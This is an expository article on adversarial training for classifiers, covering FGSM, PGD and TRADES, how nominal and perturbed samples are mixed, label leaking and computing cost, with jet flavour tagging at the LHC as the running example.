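# Adversarial training on nominal and perturbed samples, and how far its gains carry over to other data

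## Nominal models and small changes to their inputs

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models less likely to change their output when an input changes slightly. An algorithm shifts the training inputs slightly in directions that increase the model's error, and the model then trains on the shifted copies, with or without the originals. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the method practical by introducing a way to compute the shifts quickly. Researchers have since applied it to image recognition, particle physics and language models. A separate and harder question is whether a model that withstands such shifts also does better on unaltered data, such as new photographs or readings from a real detector.

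### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier takes a list of numbers that describe one item and returns a score for each possible class. For a photograph, the numbers are the pixels' brightness values. Most neural networks convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

The loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was, given the correct label. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the model's weights, the internal numbers that multiply the inputs. For each weight, the training algorithm computes how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. These rates form the gradient with respect to the weights,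 and the algorithm moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

The same calculation can be done for the inputs instead of the weights. With the weights held fixed, the gradient with respect to the inputs measures how fast the loss would rise if each input grew. Anyone who has the weights can compute this gradient and use it to tell which inputs to raise and which to lower to increase the loss the most.

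A nominal sample is collected or simulated data that has not been deliberately perturbed, and a nominal model is one trained only on nominal samples. Ordinary training rewards correct answers on those samples but does not directly penalize steep gradients around them, so a nominal model can be right about one input and wrong about a nearly identical one.

### Jets, flavour tagging and mismodelling

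Particle physics provides an unusually clear example of a model trained on one kind of data and used on another. When protons collide at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the quarks and gluons that fly out turn into jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. Flavour tagging identifies whether a jet started from a bottom quark, a charm quark, or something lighter. Bottom quarks end up inside particles that live for about 1.5 trillionths of a second, long enough to travel between a few millimetres and a few centimetres, according to *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025). Some of the tracks in a bottom jet therefore point back to a spot away from the collision, which helps identify the jet. This effect is weaker in charm jets, so they are harder to identify.

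Physicists train taggers on simulated jets because the simulation program records what started each jet, providing a label that recorded jets lack. In *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training*, Stein, Coubez and colleagues (2022) used a public set of about 11.5 million simulated jets. Their network took 184 numbers per jet, which described up to six of the jet's tracks and some properties of the jet as a whole. They rescaled each input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a shift of 0.05 is one twentieth of that input's original standard deviation.

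The simulation is good but imperfect, and the resulting differences between simulated and recorded data are called mismodelling. Some come from approximations in the physics, such as those in how quarks turn into the particles that reach the detector. Others come from the detector, whose parts may be slightly misaligned or read slightly high or low. Correcting the badly modelled inputs individually is impractical, so physicists measure how often the finished tagger is right on recorded collisions and adjust the simulation to match. *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS* (Sarkar, 2024) describes these corrections, known as scale factors, for CMS, the other large general-purpose experiment at the collider. If a tagger picks out 73% of bottom jets in simulation but 60% in recorded data, the scale factor is 60/73, or about 0.82.

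It is unsettled whether mismodelling affects better taggers more. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) compares successive ATLAS taggers and finds that performance gains came with wider gaps between data and simulation. The ATLAS Collaboration compared its current tagger, GN2, with a different predecessor and found similar agreement between data and simulation for both.

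Before physicists trust a simulation, they usually compare the distribution of each input, and the correlations between pairs of inputs, with recorded data. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shapes are not enough* that these checks rarely go much further, while a neural network uses patterns across many inputs. Tiny, coordinated shifts in the inputs can pass every check and still change the network's output.

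### Why small shifts add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect with the simplest possible model, a linear one, whose score is each input times its weight, added up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Let every input move by at most ε, the perturbation budget. To push the score up as far as possible, raise each input that has a positive weight and lower each one that has a negative weight. Every term then adds something, and the total change is

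ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose a model has 184 inputs, as in the jet example, each weight has size 0.1, and each input may move by 0.05. Moving one input changes the score by only 0.005, but moving all of them can change it by 184 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.92. If the model turns its score into a probability with the standard logistic curve, a jet with a score of 0.5 has a 62% chance of being a bottom jet. Lowering that score by 0.92 takes it to −0.42 and the probability to 40%, which changes the predicted class.

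Random shifts of the same size change the score far less, because most of them cancel out. If each input moves up or down by 0.05 with equal probability, the typical change in the score is 0.05 × 0.1 × √184, or about 0.07, roughly fourteen times smaller than the coordinated change. A model can therefore tolerate ordinary noise and still fail on deliberately chosen shifts. For the same reason, training on noise is a poor defence. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random noise in every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial samples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

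A linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of nominal images. Its error rate rose to 99% when every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, was shifted by 0.25 in the worst direction for the classifier. That is a large change, though people can still read the digits.

Many deep networks consist largely of parts that are linear over short stretches, although the networks as a whole are not linear. For a small enough ε, shifting each input value by ε in the direction that increases the loss raises it by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient with respect to the inputs. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, makes exactly this shift and takes little compute.

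With weights of a fixed size, a network's vulnerability to small input changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Real networks with more inputs start with smaller weights, which slows the growth. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard designs, vulnerability grows as the square root of the number of inputs, so quadrupling the inputs doubles it. The proof covers networks before training.

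Evidence from trained networks also supports this. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 image classifiers on three collections of pictures, each shrunk to four sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. Attacks needed less distortion on larger images. For one nominal model and a set of seed photographs, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool the model on 90% of the images fell tenfold from the smallest size to the largest. They do not settle whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks.

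A network with few inputs can still be more vulnerable than one with many. Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, attacked three networks of very different sizes. The smallest, with only 12 inputs, lost more than twice as much of its power to separate the classes as either of the others. They suggest that it relied heavily on a few dominant inputs, while the larger networks spread their reliance over many. Each network had a different task, so the comparison is loose, but the formula allows for such a result because it depends on the sum of the weights, and twelve weights of 1.5 add up to about as much as 184 weights of 0.1.

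### Measures of performance

Nominal accuracy is the share of correct answers on unperturbed inputs, and robust accuracy is the share after an attack within the budget. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right and an attack turns 270 of those 900 into errors, its nominal accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 63%. Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, and a stronger attack, such as many-step projected gradient descent (PGD), may find errors that a weaker one missed.

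The fooling ratio is the share of all inputs whose predicted class changes under attack, whether or not the original prediction was right. If the same attack also changes the prediction on 50 of the 100 inputs that the model already had wrong, the fooling ratio is 320 out of 1,000, or 32%. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used the term early on, in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. For two of the six networks they tried, they found single patterns that changed the predicted class of more than 90% of the photographs in a test set when added to every photograph.

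A fooling ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the limits on the attack. Bechtle and colleagues reported an average of 89% on simulated Higgs boson data. Their attack had to preserve the overall distributions and correlations of the inputs but could change individual collisions fairly freely. Flek and colleagues kept the change to each input of every collision close to that input's measurement uncertainty, and their fooling ratios were 2–3%.

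Accuracy can mislead when one class is much more common than another, so physicists prefer measures that do not depend on how common each class is. They choose one class as the signal, say bottom jets, treat another as background, and accept every jet whose score passes a threshold. Signal efficiency is the share of signal that passes. Background rejection, as Flek and colleagues use the term, is the share of background that fails. (The ATLAS Collaboration instead divides 1 by the share of background that passes, so if 1% passes, the rejection is 100.) A looser threshold raises efficiency and lowers rejection, so a fair comparison fixes one and reports the other.

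The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen signal jet scores higher than a randomly chosen background jet, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is random guessing. The nominal tagger of Stein and colleagues had an AUC of 0.946 for bottom against light jets. The AUC fell to 0.883 after an FGSM attack with ε = 0.05, which barely altered the distributions of the inputs. At a threshold that lets through 1% of light jets, signal efficiency fell from 73% to 60%.

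### Three meanings of "a different sample"

Papers on robustness often report that a model holds up on data it was not trained on. That can mean three things.

"Other data" can mean a perturbed copy of the test data. Stein and colleagues, for example, kept the same jets and labels but shifted the inputs by a small amount calculated from the gradient of the model under attack. Because the shifts depend on the model, two models are usually tested on different copies.

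Other data can mean a fresh draw from the same source. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could, using the same image sources and the same instructions for labellers. Accuracy still dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where chance would account for about one point. They attributed the drop to slightly harder images, because they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. A true redraw is hard to arrange after the fact. Splitting one collection at random before training, as Stein and colleagues did with their jets, avoids the problem.

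"Other data" can also mean data from another source, as when a tagger trained on simulation is applied to recorded collisions. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift, and mismodelling is one cause of it.

Robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness to mismodelling need not improve together. An attack follows the model's own gradient, while the direction of mismodelling depends on the physics and the detector, and there is no reason for the two directions to match. Stein and colleagues say that robustness and generalization are not equivalent, and that they expect their adversarially trained tagger to do better on recorded data only if the attacks resemble real mismodelling.

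*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) introduced "domain-adversarial" training for this third case. Despite the similar name, it is a different method. It trains one network to learn features that are useful for the main task but make it hard for a second network to identify which source an input came from. *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (Sarkar, 2026) describes CMS's use of both methods: a jet tagger trained on distorted inputs, and a separate tagger for tau leptons (heavier relatives of the electron) whose training aligns simulated and recorded data.

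## How nominal and adversarial samples are combined in training

Researchers who use adversarial training have to decide how thorough the attack should be, how much weight to give the nominal samples, and whether to repeat the attack as the model changes.

### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to x, and "sign" turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0. The algorithm runs the input forward through the model to get the loss, then works backward to get the gradient.

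In a small example, a linear model has weights 2 and −1, the nominal input is (0.3, 0.1), and the true class is positive. The score is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The logistic loss for a positive sample is ln(1 + e^(−score)) = 0.474. Lowering the first input or raising the second would raise the loss, so the signs of the gradient are (−1, +1). With ε = 0.2, FGSM moves the input to (0.1, 0.3). The score falls to −0.1, which changes the predicted class, and the loss rises to 0.744. An equal mix of the nominal and adversarial samples has a loss of 0.609, the average of the two.

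For a linear classifier like this one, Goodfellow and colleagues point out, FGSM finds the most damaging input that the budget allows. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so one long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x_next = Π(x_now + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_now, y)))

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves the input back within the budget whenever a step leaves it. If the budget limits each input value separately, projection clips each value to its allowed range. In the example, the first input value must stay between 0.1 and 0.5 and the second between −0.1 and 0.3. With α = 0.08, PGD moves to (0.22, 0.18) and then to (0.14, 0.26). The third step would land on (0.06, 0.34), and clipping returns it to (0.1, 0.3), the same point FGSM found.

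PGD became the standard attack for training after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used it on two image collections in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, they took 40 steps of size 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with pixel values from 0 to 255, they took 7 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. Each search began at a random point inside the budget.

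Such a search could easily get stuck at a harmless point. To check, they restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. They concluded that other attacks based only on gradients were unlikely to do much better, though the search could have missed a few points with much higher loss.

### The training loop

In its basic form, mixed training repeats these steps:

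1. Draw a mini-batch, which is a small random group of training samples with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run FGSM or PGD on the inputs.
3. Compute the loss on the nominal inputs and on the perturbed ones, with the same labels for both.
4. Combine the two losses and compute the gradient of the result with respect to the weights.
5. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the combined loss.

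The fourth step treats the perturbed inputs as constants, although changing the weights would also change what the attack produces. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the derivative of the sign function is either zero or undefined, so the weight update cannot account for this change. Mądry and colleagues justify the simplification with Danskin's theorem, a result from optimization. If the loss is smooth and the attack has found the perturbation that maximizes it, the gradient at that perturbed input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but the loss on adversarial samples still fell steadily in their experiments.

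A single update of the two-input model shows how the mix affects the weights. The learning rate is 1, so each weight moves by the full size of its gradient. Before the update, the score was 0.5 on the nominal input and −0.1 at the worst point within the budget.

| Samples used in the update | New weights | Score on nominal input | Worst score within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal only | 2.113, −0.962 | 0.538 | −0.077 |
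| Equal mix | 2.083, −0.902 | 0.535 | −0.062 |
| Adversarial only | 2.052, −0.843 | 0.531 | −0.048 |

All three updates improve both scores. The nominal update improves the nominal score most, but it also increases the sum of the weights' absolute values from 3 to 3.08. An attack can change the score by ε times that sum. The equal mix reduces the sum to 2.99, and the adversarial update to 2.90. For small ε, adversarial training acts much like a penalty on large gradients.

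### Weighted sums and mixed batches

Goodfellow and colleagues combined the two losses as a weighted sum:

combined loss = α × nominal loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss

In this formula, α is a mixing weight, unrelated to PGD's step size. The experiments used 0.5, a first guess that worked well enough that no other value was tried. The sum included each nominal sample and a copy of it perturbed with FGSM, which the algorithm recomputed as the model's weights changed.

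On MNIST, training on a mix of nominal and adversarial samples lowered one network's nominal test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. That is a difference of ten images out of 10,000, about as much as chance could produce. The result was clearer for a larger network, whose nominal test error was 1.14% with nominal training and averaged 0.78% over five runs with mixed training. Its error on FGSM samples with ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When it misclassified an adversarial sample, it still gave its wrong answer an average probability of 81.4%.

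Two years later, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the method to ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes. They replaced part of each mini-batch with adversarial samples, so an image appeared in either its nominal or its perturbed form. For a batch of m images, k of them adversarial, the loss was

(sum of nominal losses + λ × sum of adversarial losses) / ((m − k) + λk)

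"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" uses batches of m = 32 images, of which k = 16 are adversarial, and weights the loss on each adversarial image by λ = 0.3, compared with 1 for a clean image. Half the images are therefore adversarial, but they carry only 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the total weight. A "50:50 mix" can thus refer to either the number of samples or their weight in the loss.

Their attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class the model considers least likely. They also drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, because networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that value. Then they varied the number of adversarial images per batch:

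| Adversarial images out of 32 | Nominal accuracy | Accuracy under the one-step attack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Including four adversarial images per batch brought most of the gain in robustness without reducing nominal accuracy. Using more than sixteen added almost no robustness and reduced nominal accuracy further, so Kurakin and colleagues chose sixteen, half of the batch.

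That choice was based on a weak attack, which takes a single step towards the least likely class. When the researchers took many small steps instead, with the same ε of 16, accuracy was 1.5% for an adversarially trained network and 0.7% for a nominal one. Training on many-step samples did not help either, and they suspected that much larger models would be needed for it to work.

The two papers also report different effects on nominal accuracy, which rose slightly on MNIST and fell slightly on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial samples act as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. This helps when data are scarce and overfitting is the main problem. A network that already struggles to fit a large training set benefits less and may do worse.

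### Adversarial-only training

Mądry and colleagues dropped the nominal term altogether. They set out the aim as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ: the average over the data of [ the maximum over allowed shifts δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the most harmful shift of each input. The outer part is training, which searches for weights that keep the loss low even after that shift. Nominal samples serve only as starting points for the attack, but they still have some influence. The budget allows a shift of zero, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the nominal loss, and keeping the worst-case loss low keeps the nominal loss low too.

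Unlike Kurakin and colleagues, Madry and colleagues gained robustness to many-step attacks, though they used smaller images and deliberately enlarged their networks. Their wide CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Its nominal accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after nominal training. Network size mattered because some small networks that could learn the nominal task gave the same answer for every input when trained against PGD.

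Stein and colleagues trained their jet tagger only on adversarial samples. They used FGSM instead of PGD and perturbed every mini-batch with ε = 0.01.

### TRADES and the penalty for changed predictions

An attacked input can end up with the wrong class for two reasons. Either the model was already wrong about the nominal input, or it was right but the input was close enough to the boundary between classes for the attack to push it across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into these two parts and built a method, TRADES, with a term for each:

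loss = L(f(x), y) + β × the maximum over allowed x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the model's output for the nominal input and f(x′) is its output for the perturbed one. The first term is the ordinary nominal loss. The second is a penalty that grows with the difference between the two outputs, and β sets its weight (the paper writes β as 1/λ).

In the two-class version, the penalty is the logistic loss of the product of the two scores. In the worked example with β = 1, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 before the attack, giving a penalty of 0.576. After the attack, the product is 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05, and the penalty rises to 0.718.

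The penalty does not use the true label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled data. Its attack does not use the label either. Unlike ordinary PGD, it pushes the output away from the model's own nominal output, whether or not that was correct. At the nominal input the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero, so the search has to start from a tiny random shift.

Zhang and colleagues measured how β affects the tradeoff between robust and nominal accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered nominal accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it to 5 added another 6 points of robust accuracy and lowered nominal accuracy by more than 5 points. On the easier MNIST digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered nominal accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

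With a larger CIFAR-10 network and a 20-step PGD attack, they compared several methods:

| Training method | Nominal accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-only (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| Mixed loss (after Kurakin and colleagues) | 85.3% | 45.9% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% |

With β = 1, TRADES had higher nominal and adversarial accuracy than adversarial-only training, so part of the usual loss in nominal accuracy came from the training method. TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which had about 2,000 submissions. The perturbations needed to make it misclassify an image were on average 11% larger than for the runner-up.

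### Mixing ratios and separate normalization

Adversarial-only and mixed training performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, but their results differed widely on ImageNet with a strong attack. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) started with batches that contained every image in both nominal and adversarial form, using 30-step PGD with ε = 16. They then removed the nominal images a fifth at a time. Accuracy under a 2,000-step attack rose from 20.9% with all the nominal images to 39.2% with none. Kurakin and colleagues had found no benefit from making more than half of each batch adversarial, but they had measured robustness to a single-step attack.

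Xie and Yuille traced the problem to batch normalization, a common type of layer that keeps the numbers inside a network on a steady scale. For each internal feature, the layer subtracts the mini-batch mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset. During training it also keeps running averages of the means and variances for use at test time. Adversarial images produced larger means and variances than nominal ones, so averages over a mixture of the two fitted neither well.

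To fix this, they gave each kind of image its own normalization layers and shared the rest of the network. With the adversarial layers, robust accuracy was 38.3%, almost as high as when training used no nominal images. With the nominal layers, nominal accuracy was 79.3%, slightly above the 78.9% of a nominal model. But the network could not achieve both at once, because nominal accuracy was only 64.4% with the adversarial layers.

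Separate layers are not always necessary. Xie and Yuille found that ordinary mixed training produced models that resisted strong attacks when they reduced ε to 8, and they cite similar results on smaller datasets such as CIFAR-10. They suggest that the two kinds of sample differ less when perturbations are small or images are simple, so one set of averages can serve both.

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, dispute that mixed averages cause the problem. When they gave nominal and adversarial images a shared mean and standard deviation but separate learned scales and offsets, the network became just as robust as with fully separate normalization layers. They also tried types of normalization that never average over a batch, which should have solved the problem if mixed averages were the cause. One of these had worked for Xie and Yuille, but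 in the new experiments, robust accuracy under mixed training still dropped to almost zero when everything was shared. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the difference to their stronger attack, which aimed for any wrong class, while Xie and Yuille's aimed for one random class. These results suggest that the network needs a few separate weights for each kind of sample.

The weights kept separate for nominal and adversarial images can be very few. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches, usually has one extra learned input called a classification token. Rebuffi and colleagues trained two versions of this token, one for each kind of image, which added 768 weights to a network of 86 million. On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, nominal accuracy was 83.6% with the nominal token, and robust accuracy was 49.9% with the adversarial token. A fully shared network under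 the same mixed training had a nominal accuracy of 82.4% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

They also tested the mixing weight α in steps of 0.1. Lowering it from 1 (nominal samples only) to 0.4 improved both nominal and robust accuracy, to 83.8% and 52.2% respectively. Below 0.4, robust accuracy rose further but nominal accuracy fell. Equal weighting was therefore slightly worse on both measures than giving adversarial samples somewhat more weight. The optimum is specific to this network and attack, and each of the two accuracies depends on using the right token.

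*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) objects to separate layers, though, because test images aren't marked as nominal or adversarial. To avoid this problem, *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) separates the layers only during training and uses the adversarial layers for every test image. Rebuffi and colleagues instead took a weighted average of their two tokens, which gives a single model with a tunable balance between nominal and robust accuracy.

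### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, accuracy was higher on images perturbed with ε = 8 (88.7%) than on nominal images (76.6%), even though a successful attack should lower accuracy. They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to choose the direction of the perturbation, and the trained network had apparently learned to recognize the label from the perturbation.

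The two-input model shows how this is possible. FGSM moves every positive sample by (−0.2, +0.2) and every negative sample by (+0.2, −0.2), so the direction of the shift depends only on the class. A more flexible model that could detect this direction could identify the class from it alone. In deep networks the direction varies from sample to sample, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that a single step still leaves a simple, predictable pattern.

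They count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies a sample perturbed using the true label but misclassifies the same sample perturbed without using it. Leaking disappeared when they used a many-step attack or took one step towards the least likely class. With the latter, accuracy was 77.3% on nominal images and 73.4% on perturbed ones at ε = 8.

For testing, they recommend replacing the true label in FGSM with the model's own prediction. Training with the same substitution worked poorly. Accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 was 40.0%, compared with 36.7% without adversarial training and 72.2% after training with the least likely class. They also checked the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found that it leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000, too few for anyone to have noticed.

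The true label may not fully explain this effect, since *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect with perturbations computed without true labels. The paper suggests that one-step training changes the loss surface so that, for some values of ε, a step in the direction of the nominal gradient lowers the loss. The attack then fails even if the perturbation carries no information about the label.

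Under either explanation, a high score against FGSM is weak evidence that a model trained on FGSM samples is robust. Mądry and colleagues found that such models had no resistance to PGD when ε was large. When ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar samples. Stein and colleagues trained their jet tagger on FGSM samples made with true labels, but their small budget makes this somewhat less of a concern.

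### Fixed and refreshed adversarial samples

All the methods described so far generate new adversarial samples at every step, using the current weights. A simpler procedure is to attack the nominal model once, store the resulting samples and train a new model on them. The stored samples then target the weaknesses of the nominal model rather than those of the model being trained.

Suppose retraining changes the weights in the two-input example from (2, −1) to (0.5, 1). The nominal input (0.3, 0.1) now scores 0.25. The stored adversarial sample (0.1, 0.3) scores 0.35, so it is now easier to classify than the nominal input. A fresh attack would move the input to (0.1, −0.1), where the score is −0.05 and the prediction is wrong. Training on the stored sample does not correct this new weakness.

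*Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) reports that retraining image classifiers on stored samples stopped about 90% of the known adversarial samples, but generating new ones against the retrained models was not difficult.

Adversarial samples made against an earlier model can also fool a new one, because models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of samples made against the nominal network, slightly more than the 17.9% for samples made against itself. Stein and colleagues still computed separate attacks for each model and each stage of training, because the most damaging samples differ between models and between stages.

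Storing adversarial samples saves computing time. *A Simple Structure For Building A Robust Model* (2022) generates samples from several types of attack in advance and picks among them at random during training, which adds variety but takes more storage. As a compromise, *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) carries each perturbation over from one pass through the training data to the next and adds a fairly large step each time, so the perturbations partly adapt as the model changes.

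Particle physicists have also recently trained on mixtures. Flek and colleagues attack trained classifiers, then retrain on nominal and perturbed collisions together. This reduced the classifiers' vulnerability but did not eliminate it. The researchers also compare the original and retrained models on nominal test data and use the difference to estimate the uncertainty that comes from the model itself.

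Bechtle and colleagues add adversarial collisions to the training set both as a defence and as extra data when nominal samples are scarce. In the latter case, the added collisions also improved performance on unperturbed inputs. Their attack checks many candidate shifts for each input against the whole dataset, so repeating it for every mini-batch would take a lot of computation.

### Computing cost

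Most of the computation in training goes into running samples forward through the network and then backward to get gradients. If one forward and one backward run together count as a single pass, nominal training needs one pass per sample at each training step. Attacking a sample adds one pass for each step of the attack.

| Training method | Passes per original sample |
|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 |
| One-step attack on half of each batch | 1.5 |
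| FGSM, adversarial-only | 2 |
| FGSM, nominal and adversarial copies | 3 |
| 7-step PGD, adversarial-only | 8 |
| 10-step TRADES | about 12 |
| 30-step PGD, nominal and adversarial copies | 32 |

These counts are rough. For instance, a program can save one pass in the fourth row by computing the input and weight gradients of the nominal samples together. Zhang and colleagues put the typical slowdown from adversarial training at more than tenfold. With a fixed set of adversarial samples, the attack runs only once, and each training step afterwards takes no more computation per sample than nominal training.

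Taking fewer attack steps reduces computation, but it can harm mixed training more than adversarial-only training. When Xie and Yuille cut the attack from 30 steps to 5, their mixed networks with shared normalization lost nearly all resistance to the 2,000-step attack, while their adversarial-only networks became only slightly less robust.

Wong and Rice (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that a single FGSM step can be enough if it starts from a random point inside the budget. With other speed-ups, they trained a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy under PGD with ε = 8/255 in 6 minutes. An earlier fast method took 10 hours to reach the same accuracy. On ImageNet with ε = 2/255, they reached 43% in 12 hours, compared with 50 hours before.

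The one-step shortcut does not always work. When Rebuffi and colleagues used it to train their vision transformer, the model's robust accuracy was 0%, compared with 49.9% when they trained with a two-step attack. They suspect catastrophic overfitting, which Wong and Rice had identified in one-step training. A model that overfits this way resists the attack it trains on but not stronger ones.

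## What theory predicts for perturbed inputs and for new data

Adversarial training penalizes large gradients, which makes a model rely on some inputs and ignore others. Whether this helps on new data depends on which inputs remain informative in that data.

### The gradient penalty

Let g₁, …, gₙ be the entries of the loss gradient with respect to the n inputs. For a small ε, these entries play the same part as the weights of a linear model, so an FGSM step gives

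adversarial loss ≈ nominal loss + ε × (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

Mixed training gives the nominal loss a weight of α and the adversarial loss a weight of 1 − α. The nominal loss appears in both, and its two shares add up to one:

combined loss ≈ nominal loss + (1 − α) × ε × (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

When nominal and adversarial samples have equal weight, the penalty is ε/2 times the summed gradient. Training only on adversarial samples doubles the penalty. In this approximation, halving the weight of the adversarial samples has the same effect as halving ε.

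*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derived gradient penalties for several kinds of perturbation budget, and *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* proved the case where nominal and perturbed samples have equal weights. If the budget limits the straight-line length of the whole shift instead of the change to each input separately, the penalty is the length of the gradient. Training on random noise penalizes only the loss's curvature, because the first-order changes cancel out on average.

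In the two-input model from the previous section, the approximation is more accurate for small ε than for large ε. The model's gradient is (−0.755, 0.378), and the absolute values of its components add up to 1.133. For ε = 0.02, the formula predicts that an attack raises the loss by 0.0227, and the actual increase is 0.0231. For ε = 0.2, it predicts 0.227, but the actual increase is 0.270. The error comes from curvature, which the formula ignores, and grows roughly with the square of ε.

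The approximation can be less accurate for deep networks. The loss may be flat at a training sample and steep a short distance away, and a penalty computed at the sample misses the steep part. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats an older objection that gradient penalties constrain a model only very near its training samples.

The approximation is accurate for small attacks. "First-order Adversarial Vulnerability" compares CIFAR-10 networks trained with gradient penalties to networks trained on adversarial samples, and finds that their gradients, vulnerability and accuracy are nearly the same. The test attacks shifted pixels by 0.5% of their range, about a sixth of the usual size for CIFAR-10. The same experiments also showed a problem with new data, because the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images as training went on.

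### Strong and weak features

A penalty on the summed gradient is largest for models that spread their reliance over many inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a simple data model in which this effect reduces nominal accuracy.

Each sample has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is slightly above zero for positive samples and slightly below zero for negative ones. Suppose there are 100 weak features, with means of 0.2 and −0.2 and a standard deviation of 1. Each one then has the same sign as the label only 58% of the time.

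Averaging 100 of these independent features keeps the mean at 0.2 and cuts the standard deviation to 0.1. The mean is then two standard deviations from zero, so the average has the right sign 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature does.

An attack that can shift every feature by up to 0.4 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.2 to −0.2, and their average is then right only 2.3% of the time. The same attack can lower the strong feature only from 1 to 0.6. Its sign doesn't change, so it is still right 95% of the time.

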